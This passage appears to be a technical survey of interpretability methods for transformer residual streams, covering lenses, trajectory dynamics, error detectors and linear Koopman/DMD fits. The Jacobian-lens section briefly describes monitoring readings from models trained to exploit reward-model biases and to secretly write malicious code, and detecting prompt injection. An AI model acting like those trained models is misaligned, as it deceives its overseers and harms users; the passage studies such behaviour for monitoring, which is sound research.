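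They also found that harder predictions take longer to appear. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, articles and similar words typically became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. However, a common word can become readable early just because it was the lens's default. For facts with three-token answers, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later tokens, rather than when the final answer becomes readable. They found that harder mathematics problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift the computation to deeper layers, in samples of 20 per level, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps, so the architecture does not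 prevent this.

### What a lens leaves out

Even a perfectly trained lens can miss much of what a state contains, because it is trained only to match the model's next-token prediction. Suppose one entry of the state records that the user is angry, and this entry has no effect on the next token but changes the tone of the reply 20 tokens later. Reading the entry would not reduce the loss, so training does not push the lens to use it. Two states that differ only in this entry would then produce identical readings, while a probe trained to recognise anger would distinguish them.

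This gap is largest in the first half of the network. Lad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes for properties such as place and time improved sharply over those layers, while the logit lens showed little progress toward the next token. The logit lens may understate that progress because it decodes early coordinates poorly, but the probes show that the states gain information long before it appears in a decoded prediction.

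A tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If the middle layers represent "France", and states like this usually lead to the answer "Paris", the lens is trained to translate them directly into "Paris". The intermediate step, "France", is then missing from the reading. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more often than the logit lens does.

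### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method meant to recover some of these intermediate steps, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its Jacobian lens isn't trained to match a prediction. Instead, it averages the network's Jacobians from the state at layer l and token t to the final state at the same token and at later ones:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), with t′ ≥ t

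The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J_l and apply the usual normalisation and output matrix. The top words are those that the state makes more likely, on average, now or later in the text. The angry user could therefore show up in this lens if the corresponding direction tends to make words about anger more likely later in the text.

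When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. As the model processed suspicious search results, the readings identified them as a prompt injection. The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the one that exploited its reward models' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one that wrote malicious code. These examples are promising for monitoring, but the researchers already knew what the last two models had been trained to do.

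They also suppressed the directions that the lens identifies. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is better evidence than the readings alone that a model uses intermediate results. It appears to conflict with the work of Csordás and colleagues, who did not find such results building on one another through the layers. The two studies used different models and tests, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

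The new lens also has gaps. In its basic form, its vocabulary consists of single tokens, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several. Because it averages over contexts, a direction's effects may cancel out if it makes a word more likely in half of them and less likely in the rest. According to Barez and colleagues, the lens's readings for Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before that they are mostly noise, and afterwards they turn into the next-token prediction. Anthropic's researchers also report that most of the model's features lie outside the space that the lens describes, so a monitor that relied on the lens alone would miss most of the state.

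## The path of the residual stream and the detection of errors

A lens shows only the part of a state that it can decode into words. Researchers can also measure the state's path directly, such as how far it moves at each layer and how sharply it turns. These quantities are easy to compute, but several look orderly for reasons that have little to do with what the network is computing. They become more useful when a classifier learns from the whole path, although it is not clear that the motion itself helps.

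### Speed and direction

The preprint *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) borrows its approach from neuroscience, where researchers often treat the activity of many neurons as one moving state. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They recorded it twice in each of the model's 32 layers, before attention and before the MLP, so each trajectory has 64 states. Each state consists of 4,096 numbers, which they call units.

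| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | how well a unit's value predicts its next value linearly, over all passages | above 0.8 from the start, and rising |
| Cosine similarity | how closely two successive states point the same way | rises with depth |
| Velocity | length of the step, ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ | steady at first, then rising, fastest in the last third |
| Mutual information | how much a unit's value reveals about its next value, including nonlinear relationships | falls sharply in the early layers |
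| Rotations | full turns in the plane of a unit's value and its gradient | 10.74 on average, about 0 with shuffled layers |

The high correlations surprised Fernando and Guitchounts because nothing in the architecture gives an individual unit a fixed meaning. But a high correlation mostly shows that the updates are small compared with the state. The layers only add to the residual stream, so if an update is uncorrelated with a unit's value and has half its standard deviation, the unit's values before and after the update have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

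Velocity has a similar problem. If a state grows by 5% at every step without changing direction, its velocity also grows by 5% per step, although only the length of the vector has changed. In Llama, both the activations and the steps between them grow with depth, while the rising cosine similarity means that the state turns less and less. Dividing each step by the length of the state would separate the change in length from the change in direction.

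The fall in mutual information is harder to explain. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²), so it should rise from 0.51 to 1.16 as the correlation r rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the network is replacing complex nonlinear relationships with simpler linear ones. A few extreme passages could also produce a high correlation with little mutual information. The fall could also be an artefact. Their formula adds up probability densities without multiplying by the area each one covers, and densities fall when values spread out. If their code does the same, growing activations alone would lower the result.

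### Do units rotate?

To count rotations, the researchers plotted each unit's gradient against its value. The gradient is the rate at which the value changes from one half-layer to the next. They added up how much the path turned in this plane and divided the total by a full turn. The average was 10.74 rotations, or about one every three layers. They say the paths resemble "unstable periodic orbits".

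A plot of this kind turns almost any fluctuation into a rotation. A unit that repeats the values 0, 1, 0, −1 has the gradients 1, 0, −1, 0 at those points, so it completes a circle every four steps. The point moves right through the upper half of the plane while the value rises, because the gradient is positive, and left through the lower half while the value falls. Even random numbers produce rotation if we calculate the gradients from them.

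The shuffled-layer control came out near zero, which suggests that the researchers shuffled the finished points, separating each value from the neighbours that determine its gradient. This destroys the smoothness of the path along with any rotation, so the control can't distinguish an organised orbit from an ordinary fluctuation. A stricter control would shuffle the updates, rebuild the path from them and recalculate the gradients.

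"Periodic orbit" is also a strong term here. In an autonomous system, such an orbit returns the whole state to its starting point and then repeats. These plots follow one unit out of 4,096 through layers with different weights, and many of the paths spiral outward.

### Moving the state off its path

A better test for attractors is to displace the state and see whether it comes back. Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions in which the states varied most and laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane spanned by those directions. They replaced the state before attention in layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with one of these points, let the model continue, and plotted how the state moved over the next 12 half-layers.

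States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back toward the undisturbed path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and displacement at layer 31 had an even larger effect. The researchers conclude that the network has stable channels that correct errors. But layer 31 is the last one, so a state displaced there has almost no layers left in which to return. They also used a single prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and did not report what share of the displacement disappeared. Their abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", although recovery was best in the middle of the network.

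Two dimensions are too few to establish an attractor. Suppose a state has three entries, and every layer halves the differences in the first two and doubles those in the third. Two states that initially differ by (1, 1, 0.1) differ by (0.06, 0.06, 1.6) after four layers. A plot of the first two entries shows the states converging, although the total distance between them has grown from 1.42 to 1.60. In the Llama experiment, the plot leaves out 4,094 dimensions, and the replacement state had the average value in all of them. That state therefore lacked most of what distinguished the prompt, and a return within the plane does not show that any of it was restored.

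The state could also appear to return without any correction. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector to every state, the gap between the displaced and undisplaced states stays about the same size but looks smaller beside the longer path. Under the identity baseline, the gap stays constant, so only a shrinking gap is evidence of an attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large displacements may not show how the model responds to subtle ones.

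Reducing the dimensions can also make linear steps look nonlinear. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, a single-author preprint, Quemy (2026) built artificial trajectories in all 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, where each step was linear apart from a constant and some noise. When he reduced them to 16 dimensions, a quadratic formula predicted the steps better than a linear one at all 12 transitions, and its advantage was 88% as large as on the real trajectories.

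Measuring curvature in the full space avoids this. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) divides the length of a token's path by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight path has a ratio of 1. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so 25 random steps of equal length would give a ratio of about √25 = 5. A high ratio is therefore meaningful only when compared with a random control. On 100 sentences, the ratio was higher than in such a control for every model tested, which the paper calls exploratory evidence. This shows that the paths bend, but not how the bending affects the prediction.

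### A model with drift and noise

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled thousands of paths together instead of describing single ones. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into pieces of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each piece through the 24 layers of GPT-2-medium. The trajectories formed a tight bundle. Keeping only the 256 most important of the 1,024 dimensions after each layer changed the model's predictions by about a tenth of the difference between its predictions for unrelated texts.

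Their model forecasts a token's state τ layers ahead as

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

The forecasting model treats the states at each layer as a cloud, described by its principal axes, R, and its spread along each axis. To predict a state at a later layer, the model expresses the current state in the current layer's axes, multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the later spread to the current one (Λ), and uses the results as coordinates along the later layer's axes. This predicted movement, the drift, rotates and stretches the cloud as if it were an elastic solid.

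The noise, w, stands for whatever the drift misses, including the influence of the other tokens. The network is deterministic here, but the noise was close to normally distributed. Its variance in each coordinate was about 0.64 e^(0.18(t+τ)), which doubles roughly every four layers.

The forecast clouds looked much like the real ones. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart was right 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sarfati and colleagues also turned the model into a stochastic differential equation, simulated it from layer 12 to layer 16, and obtained distributions close to the true ones in the two planes they plotted. The approach also worked on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer of the three newer ones. It failed on a GPT-2 with random weights, so it captures something that training produces.

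However, matching the cloud is an easy test, because the drift gives every forecast cloud the axes and spreads of the real one by construction, even if individual tokens end up in the wrong places. Suppose one token has the state 1 and another has −1, and the next layer swaps them. The cloud has not changed, so the model forecasts no motion and gets both tokens wrong, even though its forecast cloud matches the real one exactly.

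The noise formula suggests that forecasts for individual tokens are not very good. The variance depends on the target layer but not on how far ahead that layer is, so a forecast from layer 23 to 24 would be as uncertain as one from layer 1 to 24. The identity baseline, in contrast, improves as the interval shrinks, and Sarfati and colleagues did not compare their model with it.

Quemy tested a more flexible version on Pythia-160M. For each of 25,268 vocabulary tokens, he averaged the states at all positions just before that token and followed this average through the layers. When he simulated the fitted equation from the first state onward, the tokens were too close together, with only 53% of the real spread halfway through the network. When he gave each simulated token the sequence of errors from one real token, instead of new random noise at every layer, the spread rose to between 93% and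 119% of the real value at every layer except the last. The errors therefore contain differences between tokens that persist across layers, which a simulation loses if it draws new noise at each layer.

He also found no sign that dense regions of the space attract tokens. Their steps pointed toward higher density 48% of the time, compared with 49% when he paired each step with another token's surroundings.

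Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a state may lie in its deviation from the common path, which their equation treats as random. If so, the equation could fit the bundle of paths well and still contain nothing useful to a monitor. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar equation to generated text, with one state per sentence, and lets the drift and noise switch between hidden regimes. These regimes can represent distinct types of behaviour, but only if they correspond to differences that matter.

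### Judging an answer by its motion

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) used the path to train a classifier to recognise correct answers. They gave a language model a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded the state of every token at every layer. They first tried single measures such as velocity, acceleration, curvature and path length. Velocity was the most informative, but no measure worked consistently across datasets and models.

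They then trained a small LSTM, with 4.8 million parameters, on the displacements h(l+1) − h(l). It goes through the tokens in order, reading each token's displacements from the lowest layer to the highest, and then outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Taking differences is meant to remove information that stays the same from layer to layer, such as which word the token is, so that the classifier cannot rely on the vocabulary of its training set.

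The researchers mainly tested transfer, training on one of eight question-answering datasets and testing on the others, plus a story-completion task. On Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM had higher average accuracy on unseen datasets than a linear probe on the middle layer, whichever of the eight datasets they were trained on. Averaged over the eight training sets, the LSTM scored 70.3% and the probe 64.6%. The researchers also trained detectors of toxic text on one dataset and tested them on another in which the toxicity is mostly implicit. On Llama, the LSTM scored 84.2% and the probe 79.6%.

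A classifier trained on the science questions of ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. The higher score calls for caution because transfer from a different task should rarely beat training on the same task by 12 points. Some feature of the test format may have raised it.

The comparison with the probe does not show that displacement is what transfers, because the LSTM also receives every layer and every token. Damirchi and colleagues separated these factors for some training sets. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen datasets, in percent.

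| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Displacements, ignoring their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Displacements in order (LSTM) | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Full states in order (LSTM) | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

Full states did better than displacements with one training set, about equally well with another and worse with the third, so the advantage of displacements is uncertain. Order seems to matter more consistently. The classifier that ignored it scored between 3.6 and 6.1 points lower, although it also had a different architecture.

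### Where the state is

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) comes from the same institute in Adelaide. It uses location as well as motion because the same update can mean different things depending on the state it starts from.

The full sequence of displacements omits only the starting state, because adding the displacements to that state recovers every later one. Anything the context contributes later must therefore appear in some displacement. But a small LSTM has to track this sum in 128 numbers, while the state has 4,096. The reason to add location is practical, since it gives the detector information it would otherwise have to reconstruct.

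The paper keeps the displacement LSTM and adds two restricted views of the answer's location, taken at six depths. One keeps only the direction of each state, compressed to eight numbers per depth. The other assigns the answer's final state to one of 128 learned regions. The views are restricted because a detector given the full state may learn the wording of the answers in its training set.

Each detector had to pick the correct answer from the candidates for each question. The next table shows their accuracy on unseen reasoning datasets, again in percent and for Llama 3.1 8B. This time the probe used the layer that worked best on held-out questions from its training set.

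| Trained on | Probe | Motion only | Motion and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

Adding location to motion improved the average by 7 to 12 points. More parameters do not explain this, since a motion-only detector five times the size of the combined one still scored about ten points lower. The combined detector also did best on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where motion alone was no better than a probe.

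A rerun of the displacement method, trained and tested on ARC-Challenge with the same language model, scored 62.2%, 20 points below the 82.2% that Damirchi and colleagues reported. The two papers may have scored answers differently, but a gap this large makes the original comparison hard to rely on.

A further test used a version trained so that each of the three parts makes a separate prediction. On ARC-Challenge, direction alone picked the right answer 73.2% of the time, motion alone 59.4%, and all three together 75.1%. Most of the success came from where the states were, with a small contribution from how they moved. Similarly, in the prompt-injection test with the tuned lens, a single middle-layer state often did as well as the whole trajectory. Motion did best on VitaminC, a set of claims to check against a passage, so it is not redundant everywhere. These figures come from one training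 run.

The detectors trained on reasoning questions also transferred to factual errors. On three sets in which each wrong option changes one fact in a correct text, the combined detector scored 52%, 58% and 70%, well above motion alone. But choosing the option to which Llama gave the highest probability scored higher, at 58%, 72% and 75%. The detector did slightly better than this baseline on VitaminC (67% against 65%) and much better on the reasoning sets (73% against 55%).

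Shortcuts in the datasets are a concern for all these methods. The August paper excluded two popular benchmarks because choosing the shortest answer was correct on 89% of one and 96% of the other. On the benchmarks it kept, this rule does worse than chance, which the paper presents as reassuring. But on OpenBookQA the shortest answer was right only 3.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. Ties in length may explain part of this. If they don't explain all of it, a detector could gain accuracy by avoiding short answers, so choosing the longest answer would be a useful extra baseline.

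Despite the paper's title, a "reasoning error" here is a wrong option in a multiple-choice test. Neither study tested whether the detector could find a faulty step in reasoning the model had written itself. The August paper also tested only whether the correct answer scored higher than the other options, so the score of a single answer has no established meaning. A monitor for a model in use usually has only one answer to judge, and it needs a threshold that works across questions.

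## One linear map for all layers

The error detectors learn from trajectories, but they do not provide a rule for where a state goes next. Sarfati and colleagues' model does, with a different rotation and stretch for every pair of layers. A much simpler rule would use the same matrix A at every layer:

h(l+1) ≈ A h(l)

The eigenvalues of A would then show which patterns in the state grow, fade or persist with depth, as they did for the recurrent network that Naiman and Azencot studied. One matrix can predict a language model's next state with an average error of less than 20%, even though a transformer's layers are nonlinear and have different weights. Most of this accuracy is possible because the state changes little from one layer to the next.

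### How a nonlinear rule can become linear

The theoretical basis for such a fit is the Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931. It makes a nonlinear rule linear by following functions of the state instead of the state itself. Suppose a state has two entries that change at each step as follows:

a → 0.9a

b → 0.5b + a²

No matrix acting on a and b can produce the a². But we can add a third number, c = a², to the list. Each step multiplies a by 0.9, so it multiplies c by 0.81, and the rule becomes

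a → 0.9a

b → 0.5b + c

c → 0.81c

This describes the same motion and is linear in a, b and c.

In general, let the state x move to F(x), and let g be any function that turns a state into a number. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new function, which gives the value that g will have one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo show in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator* (2024) that K is linear even if F is not. This is because evaluating the sum of two functions one step later gives the same result as evaluating each function one step later and adding the values.

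There are infinitely many functions, but a computer needs a short list. Three functions were enough in the example because the next value of each is a linear combination of the same three. Such a list is often hard to find. If the rule is x → x², tracking x means adding x² to the list, then x⁴, x⁸ and so on. For positive x, log x alone would be enough, because each step doubles it.

Every deterministic system has a Koopman operator, so its existence is no evidence that a transformer is nearly linear. Whether the transformer is nearly linear depends on how well a short list of functions of its state works. Ordinary dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) uses the simplest list, the entries of the state. In extended DMD, researchers choose the functions by hand. They can also train a network to find the functions, as Aswani and Jabari (2026) do in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation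 Dynamics* for representations moving through a network's layers.

### Dynamic mode decomposition

DMD finds the matrix that best maps each observed state to the next, and then splits it into separate patterns of motion:

1. Put the observed states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and put the successor of each state in the same column of a matrix Y.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of X and keep its r largest singular values, so that X ≈ UΣV*. The columns of U are the r directions that account for most of the states' size.
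3. Solve for the matrix within these directions, Ã = U*YVΣ⁻¹.
4. Compute the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of Ã, and convert each eigenvector into a mode, φ = YVΣ⁻¹w, which is a direction in the original space.

Each step of the fitted system multiplies a mode by its eigenvalue. If the first state contains the modes in amounts b₁, b₂ and so on, the forecast k steps later is b₁λ₁ᵏφ₁ + b₂λ₂ᵏφ₂ + …

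We can do a small case by hand. Let the observed states be (1, 1), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.81, 0.25). The first two go into X and the last two into Y. If the top row of A is (p, q), it has to turn the first state into 0.9 and the second into 0.81:

p + q = 0.9

0.9p + 0.5q = 0.81

The solution is p = 0.9 and q = 0. The bottom row must produce 0.5 and 0.25, so its entries are 0 and 0.5. The matrix is therefore diagonal, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and its modes are the two coordinate axes. After k steps the state is (0.9ᵏ, 0.5ᵏ), so the next one should be (0.729, 0.125). Only a fourth observation could test this, because the first three give four equations for four unknowns and the map had to fit them exactly.

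This calculation kept both singular values. In larger problems, researchers often choose r so that the directions they keep account for, say, 95% of the variance, a rule that *A Neural Operator based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2025) gives as an example. Here, the first direction alone accounts for 98% of the sum of squares, so that threshold would give r = 1. DMD would then return a single eigenvalue of about 0.74, which matches neither true eigenvalue.

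### How much does copying explain?

In the preprint *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti applied DMD to seven open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and fitted one matrix of rank 100 per subject. Their main example, Qwen2.5-3B, has 36 layers and states of 2,048 numbers, so each matrix has to fit 3,600 transitions.

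They predicted each state from the true state one layer earlier. The error, which is the distance between the predicted and true states divided by the length of the true state, averaged 0.184. They also reported 1 − error², which they call the variance explained. It averaged 0.91 over all layers but varied greatly with depth.

| Step in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Input vectors to layer 1 | −0.04 |
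| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Each step from layer 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

At the first step, the matrix did slightly worse than a prediction of all zeros, which would score 0. The other models had similar profiles. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the interior layers are nearly linear and the layers at both ends are strongly nonlinear.

The 0.99 score means little without the identity baseline, which predicts the next state by copying the current one. On five of the subjects, copying gave an average error of 0.245, while DMD gave 0.190. Putting these averages into the paper's formula gives copying a score of 1 − 0.245², or about 0.94, and DMD a score of about 0.96. Both are above the reported 0.91 because squaring the errors before averaging gives more weight to the few bad layers. Most of the high score therefore reflects how similar neighbouring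 states are.

Kayal and Dashti report this baseline themselves and describe DMD's 22% lower error as the part that goes beyond continuity. The error of copying is the distance the state moves, so we can also express the gain as a share of that motion. Copying leaves a squared error of 0.060 and DMD leaves 0.036, so the matrix explains roughly 40% of the squared motion, which is a real improvement but far from a complete description of what the layers do.

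The paper also gives the baseline only as an average over layers, so it is unclear where the improvement occurs. The four worst steps in the table account for nearly half of DMD's total error, and the gain over copying could likewise be concentrated in a few steps. Some of the gain might come from the state's norm growing with depth. A baseline that multiplies the state by a single growth factor would show how much the rest of the matrix contributes.

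The score can also be high because it compares the error with the length of the state, not with the differences between states. Suppose half of all states are (10, 1) and the other half are (10, −1). A model that always predicts (10, 0) has an error of about 0.1 and a variance explained of 0.99, even though it misses the only difference between the states. A large shared component is realistic, since Farid found that the average direction of GPT-2's token vectors had a length of about 0.8.

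The low scores at the ends also don't show that those layers are nonlinear, because each matrix has to fit all 36 steps, and most of them are in the interior. If 35 layers left the state unchanged and one multiplied it by 5, every layer would be linear, but no single matrix could fit them all. Fitting a separate matrix to the first layer would test for nonlinearity directly.

Kayal and Dashti tested whether nonlinear functions of the state would help, using a version of DMD that describes each state by its similarity to other states (a Gaussian kernel). Its error ranged from 0.64 to 11.83 across ten settings, clearly worse than linear DMD. Copying also beat all ten settings, which suggests that this kernel fits the data badly. Adding nonlinear functions to the state's own entries could not fit the same data worse than a linear map, because least squares could set the extra coefficients to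 zero.

### Near-linearity between neighbouring layers

A separate matrix for each pair of layers removes the problem of differing weights. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted such matrices to models including GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2. They first subtracted the average state at each layer, so a shared vector could not raise the score. They then scaled the two sets of states, X and Y, to the same total size and computed

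linearity = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. The score is 1 if some matrix maps every state exactly to its successor. In the models they tested, it was close to 1 and reached 0.99.

However, small updates alone can produce a high linearity score, just as they can produce high correlations of the kind Fernando and Guitchounts measured. If an update is 10% as large as the state and no linear map can predict any part of it, the best matrix is the identity, apart from a scale factor. This matrix leaves a squared error of 0.01/1.01, so the score is 0.99.

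Razzhigaev and colleagues checked for this by subtracting each state from the next and measuring how well a linear map predicts the difference. The scores dropped markedly, and they found that each layer's contribution was small compared with the state. They therefore caution that the linearity is less straightforward than it first appears. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies these measures to models that also take images. It also computes one score with the residual part and one without it, and it treats text and image tokens separately.

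The two properties can move in opposite directions. When Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pushed neighbouring states to point the same way, the updates became less linear and the models did better on language tests. The larger model, with 650 million parameters, improved its average score on the SuperGLUE benchmark from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for the smaller change between layers with more nonlinear processing, but they did not test this explanation.

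An average can also hide rare but important exceptions. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear fit had small errors for most tokens and very large errors for a few. Razzhigaev and colleagues suspect that the tokens with large errors carry features that strongly affect the model's behaviour.

Copying works as a baseline only because residual connections keep the coordinates comparable from one layer to the next. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) found that in residual networks, the states of neighbouring layers had high cosine similarity for most inputs. Without residual connections, a layer could rotate all its states and the next layer could undo the rotation, so a low cosine similarity would not mean the content had changed. Updates in residual networks can still be large. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (Tomar, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) measured several image-processing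 transformers and found that in some, the late layers added updates longer than the states themselves.

### Spectral fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti used the modes mainly to compare topics. They ranked the modes by how much each contributes to reconstructing the trajectories, and called the space spanned by the top 50 a topic's "spectral fingerprint". To compare two fingerprints, they computed the principal angles θ₁, θ₂, … between them and used √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …) as the distance. With only one mode per topic, the distance would be the angle between two lines.

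In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities or social sciences, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. The fingerprints were also reproducible. When the researchers split each subject's questions into two halves and computed a fingerprint from each, 97% of the first-half fingerprints were closest to the same subject's second-half fingerprint, compared with about 2% by chance. Across all seven models, the nearest neighbour was in the same category 63% to 74% of the time, and the two halves of a subject matched 93% to 100% of the time.

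Unexpectedly, college computer science, econometrics and computer security all had machine learning among their three nearest subjects. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared quantitative computation to these subjects.

The fingerprints may not depend on how the states change across layers. Questions about one topic share words and concepts, so their states probably point in similar directions whatever the layers do. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with static descriptions, such as the average state or the main directions in which a topic's states vary.

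Their own results suggest that a static description might do just as well. They varied the number of modes from 1 to 100, the full rank of the matrix. With all 100 modes, the fingerprint is the whole space, so it no longer matters how DMD divides that space into modes. Since each state is close to its successor, this space should nearly coincide with the one spanned by the main directions of the states themselves. Category agreement with all 100 modes was again 72%. Agreement with a measure of similarity between the subjects' names was also almost the same with 50 modes (75%) as with 100 (74%).

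### Replacing layers with a matrix

A matrix with a small prediction error can still lose information that the network uses. We can test for this by replacing the layers with the matrix and checking whether the network still works. The identity baseline then amounts to deleting the layers, which is hard to beat in the middle of a transformer, where Lad and colleagues found that deleting a single layer often did little damage.

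Razzhigaev and colleagues compared removing the layers with the highest linearity scores to replacing them with linear maps. Replacing the layers harmed the models' predictions of Wikipedia text less than removing them did. But the researchers had also trained the maps to imitate the original layers' outputs, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the linear form from that of the extra training.

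*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) computes the best linear replacement for the MLP part of a transformer layer directly by least squares. It then adds a small term that multiplies entries of the state together, to measure how much of the remaining error such products explain. Where the linear replacement works well, it needs only an eighth of the parameters. The paper concludes that how well a block can be replaced depends on what it has learned, not on the architecture.

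The importance of nonlinear functions is easier to see in a network without residual connections. Sugishita and colleagues trained such a network, with five hidden layers of 20 units each, to recognise handwritten digits. They replaced all the nonlinear processing between the first and last hidden layers with one matrix that acted on a chosen list of functions.

| Functions of the first hidden layer | Number of functions | Accuracy |
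|---|---|---|
| The 20 entries and a constant | 21 | 79.71% |
| Also products of two entries | 231 | 93.54% |
| Also products of three entries | 1,771 | 95.67% |
| Original network | – | 95.62% |

The purely linear version lost about 16 percentage points, and using products of up to three entries recovered all of them. Using products alone would be impractical for Qwen2.5-3B, because a state with 2,048 entries has more than two million pairwise products.

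Another way to extend the list is to include earlier states, called "delay coordinates". A pendulum's position does not determine where it will be next, since it could be swinging either way, but two successive positions do. *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2024) used delay coordinates to replace single layers of small multilayer networks. One network sorted points in a plane by their region in a yin-yang symbol. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 91.3%, 75.8% or 97.3%, depending on the replacement. On handwritten digits, the best replacement reached 95.8%, compared with 97.2% for the original network.

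These results show that a linear operator can sometimes replace a layer, but the method required changing the network. DMD with delays needs more than the one transition that a single layer provides, so Aswani and colleagues inserted extra trained layers to lengthen the trajectory. The operator therefore describes a trajectory that does not occur in the original network.

Aswani and Jabari have since applied DMD to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them as tokens. Kayal and Dashti describe this 2026 preprint as testing whether one low-rank linear operator can replace several consecutive layers. A matrix that acts on each token separately cannot move information between tokens, a limit that Tomar and colleagues point out for linear replacements in general. If two images give a patch the same state but differ elsewhere, attention can update that patch differently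 in each image, while the matrix has to give the same result for both.

### Predicting one step or the whole path

Kayal and Dashti's prediction errors do not build up, because every prediction starts from a true state. To replace many layers, or to forecast the effect of an intervention many layers later, the model has to compute each state from its own previous prediction, so after k layers it has multiplied the starting state by Aᵏ.

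Small errors can then become large. Suppose a network multiplies one entry of its state by 0.9 at every layer, and the fitted matrix uses 0.92. The forecast is 2% too large after one layer and 93% too large after 30. Errors in different directions can also partly cancel, so a one-step error does not determine how far a rollout will drift.

Kayal and Dashti report no rollouts. A rollout from the input would start badly, because the variance explained at the first step was below zero. Starting at layer 3 would make more sense, and comparing the forecast for layer 33 with a copy of the layer 3 state would be a useful test. Copying gets worse as the state moves away from its starting point, so a model that had learned how the state changes should beat copying by more over 30 layers than over one.

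A nonlinear rule can stay accurate over a long rollout. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, divided the layers of a vision transformer into a few groups and replaced each group with a single transformer layer applied repeatedly. They trained these layers first on the original model's states and then on the layers' own outputs, to make them robust to their own errors. For DINOv2, two repeating layers kept 96% of the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's output, and three kept 98%. The replacement also had to reproduce the states at every intermediate layer, which is a harder test than matching the output alone.

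Jacobs and colleagues take this as evidence that the network reuses a small number of computations. Tomar and colleagues disagree, arguing that small residual updates make neighbouring states similar even if no layer repeats another's computation. They replaced each group with one transformer layer that runs only once, and report that on ordinary photographs the resulting networks are competitive with the originals at half the depth. The two replacements take different paths to similar end points. A working replacement shows that a simpler computation is possible, but the original network may still do something else.

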